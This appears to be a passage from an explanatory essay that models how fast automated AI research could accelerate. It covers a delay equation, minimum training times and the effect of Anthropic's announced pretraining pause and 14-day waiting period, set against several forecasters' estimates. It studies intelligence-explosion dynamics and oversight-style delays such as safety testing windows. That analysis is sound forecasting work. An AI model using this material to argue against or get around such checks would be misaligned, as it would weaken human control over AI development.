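When r is above 1 and there is no delay, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite on a definite date. Physical limits would prevent this in reality, but the date indicates how sudden the acceleration would be. With any fixed delay, however short, efficiency in the equation remains finite at every date.

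To see why, multiply both sides of the equation by β × A^β. This gives

d(A^β)/dt = β × θ × A(t−τ)^λ

and adding up the changes since date 0 gives

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + β × θ × ∫ A(s−τ)^λ ds, for s from 0 to t

Take the first six months, with τ at six months. Everything inside the integral refers to efficiency before date 0, which is already known and finite. The integral is therefore finite, and because β is positive, so is A. In the second six months, the integral depends on efficiency during the first six, which has just been shown to be finite. The same reasoning covers the third six months, then the fourth, and so on to any date. (If β were negative, so that improvements became easier to find, A could become infinite within a single interval even with a fixed workforce.)

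Efficiency can still grow extremely fast. The next table uses λ = 1, β = 0.5 and θ = 1 per year, so r is 2. The AI researchers use software with an efficiency of 1 for the first six months.

| Years | Efficiency without delay | Efficiency with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.2 |
| 2 | Infinite | 8.2 |
| 3 | | 56 |
| 4 | | 2,200 |

Efficiency increases about sevenfold in the third year and 40-fold in the fourth. The total gain passes a million-fold shortly before the end of the fifth year, compared with just before the end of the second without a delay. A million-fold gain is the lower end of the range Forethought assumes is possible before software reaches its limits, so the delay matters even if efficiency can never go much higher.

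### Growth from one delay to the next

With r above 1, the most recent part of the integral eventually outweighs everything before it, because the newest AI researchers are so much more productive than their predecessors. A(t)^β is then roughly proportional to A(t−τ)^λ, apart from factors that grow much more slowly. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

ln A(t) ≈ r × ln A(t−τ)

Each delay therefore eventually multiplies the logarithm of efficiency by about r. With r = 2, an efficiency of a thousand would become about a million after one delay and about a trillion after two. This is faster than exponential growth, which adds a constant amount to the logarithm in each period. The pattern takes time to appear, and in the last six months shown in the table, the logarithm grew by a factor of only 1.4.

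The acceleration is much gentler when r is only slightly above 1. With r = 1.2, Forethought's central estimate, the logarithm takes 3.8 delays to double even after the pattern is established, or almost two years if each delay is six months. Chan and colleagues list long training runs among the things that could limit progress even if the capability gap between successive generations of AI keeps growing. The equation describes this situation, with ever larger gains arriving at fixed intervals.

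### When each generation is shorter than the last

Better AI researchers may also shorten the delay. This is easier to describe in generations, because laboratories train models one at a time. The generation time runs from when one AI system starts research to when its improved successor takes over, including the research that goes into the successor and the successor's training, testing and deployment.

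Suppose the first generation takes 6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The generations take 6 months, 4.8, 3.84 and so on, and the total is

6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

An unlimited number of generations would fit into 30 months. If each one doubled efficiency, efficiency would become infinite at the end of that time. The interval-by-interval argument still shows that efficiency is finite at the end of every generation, but every generation ends before the 30 months are up, so the argument doesn't apply to any later time.

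This requires implausibly short generations. The 20th would take less than three days and the 30th about seven hours, including all research, training and testing. If each generation must take at least a month, the first nine still take 26 months in total, but only four more finish by month 30. Efficiency doubles with each generation, so by then it has risen about 8,000-fold, and it continues to double every month.

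A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in finite time, whatever the value of r. It does little to slow the early generations, so a forecaster looking at the first year or two after automation needs to know how quickly the generation time falls towards the minimum.

### Can training keep up?

The largest training runs now take months, which would allow only a few model generations a year. Forethought argues that this would slow an acceleration but not necessarily stop it. As research speeds up, a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the next model more capable. If a better method halves the compute a model needs, the same chips can train that model in half the time.

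Forethought models this by assuming that the length of training must halve each time the pace of software progress doubles. If software would otherwise double N times before the pace of progress doubled, it now has to double N + 1 times, because the laboratory uses the extra doubling to speed up training. Forethought's rough central figure for N is 5 in cases where progress accelerates.

If software at first doubles every 11 days and the pace of progress doubles after every five doublings, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. If nothing limited progress, infinitely many doublings would fit into 2.9 months. If retraining raises the five doublings to six, progress still accelerates, but more slowly: each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, and the total is 3.4 months.

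Forethought then reran its full simulation, which also includes limits on how good software can become. The probability that at least three years of AI progress would occur within one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. For ten years of progress, it was 19% and 17%. The probabilities are slightly higher with retraining partly because, when progress slows near the limits, the laboratory can train for longer and get more capable models, which makes the slowdown more gradual.

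The 11 days come from Forethought's assumptions that software has been doubling every three months, by a measure that includes gains in capability, and that full automation makes it double eight times as fast. Forethought treats the initial training time as already included in that eightfold speed-up, so its retraining calculation leaves out the hardest step. If training still took three months when automation began, software would double eight times during a single run, and the AI researchers could not use that 256-fold gain until the run ended. A gap that large would sharply reduce progress in the delay equation.

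The laboratory could try to cut its training runs to 11 days immediately. That would take an eightfold efficiency gain, which is small compared with the million-fold or larger gains that Forethought thinks possible. But the laboratory would give up the more capable model it could have trained with that eightfold gain.

### The case for a minimum

Trammell gives reasons to doubt that training can keep getting shorter. Some computations in training runs and experiments can't start until earlier ones finish. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten each one. Suppose a training run consists of 100,000 updates to a model's weights, and each update builds on the last and takes at least a second. The run then takes at least about 28 hours, however many chips the laboratory has.

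Only some efficiency gains would reduce that minimum. A method that lets a model learn as much from half as many updates would halve it. A method that does less computation in each update needs fewer chips, but it may save little time if the chips already spend much of each update waiting for one another. Under Forethought's rule, both kinds of gain shorten training equally.

Experiments could also set a minimum delay. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* finds that in its baseline model, labour can replace compute easily enough for an explosion to be possible, but not in an alternative model where the relevant experiments are close to the size of the largest training runs. Experiments that large would take a long time as well as a lot of compute, so AI researchers would spend much of each generation waiting for results. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers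 can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and might learn to do so better. But such extrapolations have been badly wrong before, including Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

Trammell's broader argument is about how many researchers can usefully work at once. He compares an AI laboratory to a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test several rounds of changes. The ability to divide up research and recombine the results, which he calls parallelization technology, may also improve. If it improves at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, the usual conclusions about r hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but later.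 If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody has measured which case applies to AI. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, then seeing when adding more agents stops helping. Chan and colleagues likewise say there is no direct evidence of how much slow processes such as training would hold back automated research.

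The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the arguments for a minimum do not show that it is close to today's training times. Progress could become many times faster before a minimum of a day or two mattered much. But if experiments near the largest scale are necessary and take weeks, the minimum could prevent most of the acceleration that Forethought simulates.

### Improvements that need no retraining

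An AI laboratory can make its researchers more productive without training a new model from scratch. Better serving code lets the same chips run more copies of a model. Forethought's other examples include storing results for reuse, sending easy tasks to smaller models, and removing unnecessary weights. Better tools and instructions can help a model complete more of the tasks it attempts. Trammell cites Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as a way to use more compute on one project. Many of these changes can take effect within days. Further reinforcement learning takes longer but still doesn't require a new pretraining run.

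The delay equation can include such gains by splitting efficiency into a part that helps immediately and a part that has to wait. Let w be the immediate share of each gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Effort is then

I(t) = A(t)^w × A(t−τ)^(1−w)

In the example with r = 1, θ = 3 and a six-month delay, setting w = 1/2 raises the steady growth rate from 1.9 to 2.3 a year.

Growth can still become infinite if part of each gain is immediate, even when the rest arrives after a fixed delay. Within any one interval, the delayed part of effort is finite and known, but the immediate part still feeds back on itself. This feedback becomes explosive if w × λ is larger than β, or equivalently if w × r is larger than 1. More than half of each gain would have to be immediate if r = 2, and more than 83% if r = 1.2.

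A share that high seems unlikely to last. Forethought suspects that improvements made after pretraining have strongly diminishing returns while the underlying model stays the same. If so, a laboratory might progress rapidly after each new model and then slow down until the next one is ready. A short measurement taken during a rapid period would overstate the loop's average speed.

### Lags measured under human research

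Even an accurate estimate of the lag in past research may be a poor guide to τ. That lag ends when a gain is measured, usually as a public score, whereas an automated loop closes as soon as the new system starts work inside the company. The loop can therefore be weeks or months shorter than the lag in public data.

Automation would also shorten the coding stages more than the training runs, so computation would account for a larger share of the remaining delay. Managers would have reason to reorganise their work around speed. If waiting six months for a training run meant doing without a tenfold improvement in AI researchers, they would probably start smaller runs more often.

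Other changes could slow the loop. Forethought assumes that a company never pauses to understand its new systems, check that they are safe or assess legal risks. Such pauses would add time to every generation, and the checks might take longer as systems become more capable. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects that some problems in advanced models, such as those that emerge in large groups of agents or over long tasks, will be harder to find in a short test.

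The average lag also becomes less informative as growth speeds up. If half the AI researchers in the r = 1 example use software that is one month old and half use software that is eleven months old, the average age is still six months. With θ at 3, growth settles at 2.1 a year, close to the 1.9 when all the software is six months old. With θ at 30, it settles at 12.5 rather than 6.3, because almost all the useful research comes from the half with newer software. A forecaster who knew only the average lag would be wrong by a factor of two with θ at 30, but the error would be small for slow human-led research.

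### Anthropic's deliberate delays

AI companies can also add delay on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two such delays. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his passage on the first, which postponed pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

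The second measure is a waiting period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and proposes that the law require a longer wait, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

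The postponement happens once and makes one model late, while the waiting period adds 14 days to τ for as long as it is in force. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a rule like the waiting period as one that lets a company do AI research only with models that are at least a certain age, or that are no more capable than those it had already trained that long ago. It distinguishes this rule from a freeze, which sets a fixed limit on the capability of models used for research. In the delay equation, a freeze holds effort constant, so growth keeps slowing as improvements become harder to find.

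Neither of Anthropic's measures stops research. annawang's version of a waiting period explicitly lets a company continue training a model while earlier checkpoints wait. If the rule also blocked training, researchers would keep finding better methods, and the company could apply them all at once when training resumed. The same could happen with Anthropic's postponed run, since the model it starts training in January can include improvements found after November.

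Anthropic did reduce its research effort in another way. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and other projects. If they stay there, the effect on capabilities research could outlast the six weeks.

### Why six weeks might cost only two or three days

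Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much a six-week postponement of pretraining would slow progress. The estimate comes from a simulation of how AI research could become automated, maintained by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. In the simulation, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

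The delay equation shows how a six-week interruption in software updates can set research back by only about two days. Suppose a laboratory is growing at 1.9 a year, as in the example with r = 1 and a six-month delay. For six weeks, it can't give its AI researchers newer software, but they keep working and then catch up. Over those six weeks, their software is on average three weeks older than it would have been, which makes it about 10% less efficient. With λ at 0.5, progress is about 5% slower, and 5% of six weeks is about two days. If the laboratory had stopped all research instead, it would have lost the full six weeks.

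Lifland's simulation is much more detailed, so the close agreement is partly luck. The calculation also treats progress as smooth, so it understates the delay's effect if the postponed model could do kinds of research that the current one can't. Amodei and Lifland can both be right about how much the postponement matters, because a model that is six weeks late may matter a good deal to Anthropic's competitive position while barely changing how fast its researchers discover new methods.

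A 14-day wait eventually delays progress more than the six-week postponement if the company applies it to every new model. In the same example, raising τ by 14 days lowers the growth rate from 1.88 to 1.83. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about three days longer, so a thousandfold gain (about ten doublings) arrives a month late. Lifland also finds longer delays for later milestones.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much such a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They explain that the delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead estimate the effect of limiting the share of its compute that a company may spend on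 capabilities research.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
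| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15% limit on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The limit on compute has a larger effect because it reduces research effort directly and from the first day. A waiting period has almost no effect while models improve slowly, but it becomes more restrictive as generations get shorter. In the example where each generation takes 20% less time than the last, the 20th takes less than three days. If every new system had to wait 14 days before taking over, no generation could be shorter than that, so the number that fit into 30 months would be finite rather than unlimited. Amodei calls the waiting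 period a "control rod" for the automated loop, which is a fair comparison for the later generations, but a 14-day wait would do little to slow the first few.

Häggström, who considers a 14-day wait far too short, supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six such waits add up to 84 days, but they delay the company by less than that if it keeps doing useful research during each one.

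### What the small delays depend on

The estimates of two and four weeks assume the 14-day wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid automation. Lifland assumes the 60- to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and calls this assumption generous. A real rule would probably exempt minor updates, so a company could divide a large improvement into several small ones. annawang suggests preventing this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, rather than with the version immediately before it.

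The results also depend on how quickly AI systems become good at research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes some of the assumptions in the AI Futures Project's model and changes one of them. The original model assumes that compute grows on a fixed schedule, regardless of AI progress. It also assumes that AI systems' research taste, their judgement about which experiments to run, improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace.

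ronbodkin divides research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at larger scale, which an AI system can practise because it soon learns the answer. The other is judging whether a better score reflects something of real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve at the original rate, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all white-collar work arrives in June 2027 in ronbodkin's model, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July. If the second skill improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the date moves to February 2029.

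That 20-month change is far larger than the effect of any waiting period in the table. It also affects what a wait would achieve. If systems improve quickly enough to reach the milestone by mid-2027, only a few generations have to wait. A slower path could include more generations and give a company more time to test each one. But if most of the remaining difficulty is finding out what works in the real world, the time that takes may limit the loop more than either training or a 14-day rule.
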